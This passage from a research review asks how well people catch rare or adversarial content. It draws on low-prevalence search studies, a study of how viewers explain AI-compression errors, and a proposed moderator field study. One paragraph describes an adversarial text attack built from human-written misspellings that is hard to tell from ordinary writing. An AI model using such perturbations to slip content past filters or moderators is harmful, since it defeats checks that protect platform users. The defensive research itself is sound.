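Readers who seldom met an altered text would probably come to need stronger evidence before flagging one, without intending to. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching pictures become much less accurate when the target is rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one search in ten contains one. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, rarity typically lowers both hits and false alarms, as a stricter threshold would, and people also seem to stop searching sooner.

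Professionals also miss rare targets at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, which made cancer common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the later review. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that new airport screeners miss rare targets too.

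People seem most likely to miss extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Rarity doesn't always make people miss more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Crude misspellings might also stand out even when rare, while a faint pattern or a slightly odd synonym might not. But reading a post differs from searching an X-ray for a tumour, and nobody seems to have tested this with adversarial items.

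If the effect does carry over, more effort alone may not fix it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame the misses on drifting attention, which is hard to avoid during hours of repetitive checking. Of the seven remedies in an earlier study by Wolfe's group, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It combined short bursts of searches in which targets were common with feedback on whether people had been right. It also increased false alarms, so checkers on a platform would suspect more genuine posts.

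### What people make of an oddity

People who notice something odd still have to decide what caused it. *When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026) studied this using errors from AI image compression, which stores very little of a picture and uses a neural network to reconstruct the rest. The reconstruction can change the content without leaving an obvious flaw. In one photograph, the number 8 engraved on a camera lens became a 6, and in another, a crescent-moon tattoo became a full moon. Nobody designed these errors to fool a model or a person, so the study is not adversarial.

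The participants were 115 computer science students. They imagined that a photograph they had posted had gone viral, and compared the original with the version another person received. Each student saw 12 such pairs. When they noticed a difference, they rated whether it could cause misunderstandings, whether it came from intentional editing, and whether it came from uncontrolled distortion such as compression. The six-point rating scale ran from "certainly not" to "certainly".

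| Difference in rating, in points | Could cause misunderstandings | Intentional editing | Uncontrolled distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compression that changed the content, against the other pictures | +0.98 | +0.99 | −0.71 |
| JPEG compression, against the other pictures | −1.03 | −1.11 | +0.79 |

Students tended to suspect deliberate editing when AI compression had changed a picture's content, and distortion when they saw the blocks and blurring of JPEG compression. The two rows overlap considerably because three of the five compressed pictures each student saw without such content changes were JPEGs. The first row therefore partly reflects how easily people recognise JPEG flaws.

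Unfamiliarity with AI compression may explain the pattern. Most of the students said they understood conventional compression, but only 32% had heard of AI compression. People who don't know that software can accidentally turn an 8 into a 6 may reasonably conclude that someone did it on purpose. The researchers also picked the pictures by hand, so the size of the effect depends on which ones they chose. And every student had the original; a lens marked 6 would have looked normal without it.

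If people judge adversarial images in a similar way, reviewers might dismiss faint noise as poor compression and let the picture through. They might also blame the sender for a change the sender didn't know about.

Strange text has even more innocent explanations. Dyrmishi's questionnaire let people choose only between "written by a human" and "computer-altered", but a reader outside the laboratory can blame a strange word on haste, poor English or a bad translation. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes use of this with an attack built from more than 600,000 altered spellings and similar changes that people had written themselves. The paper reports that the results are hard to tell from ordinary human writing, and so less likely to arouse suspicion.

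### The missing field study

No field study appears to have measured how often moderators, fact-checkers or reviewers catch adversarial content. The closest evidence shows only which tricks people use to write it. This evidence comes from the collection by Le's group and from Chen and colleagues, who print five real posts from Chinese social media with altered characters or irrelevant additions.

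The hospital study is a good model for testing this. A platform could add test posts to its moderators' normal queue, with about one altered post in every hundred. It would also need unaltered posts and posts with ordinary typing mistakes, to see whether moderators treat them differently from attacks. The moderators would agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they would happen. The harmful examples could be posts the platform had already removed. The researchers would record what each moderator decided and why. Later, the same moderators would judge the same posts in a batch in which half were altered. Comparing the two sets of results would show how far laboratory studies exaggerate detection.

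The study would have to be large. With 50 altered posts, the queue would need 5,000 posts in all, and a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take roughly 400 altered posts in a queue of 40,000.

Even this would cover only posts that reach a moderator. To estimate how much adversarial content human checks stop overall, the researchers would also have to pay people to closely read a random sample of posts that the filter passed and nobody reported. For abuse and fake news, they should also count how many users saw each post before a moderator removed it.
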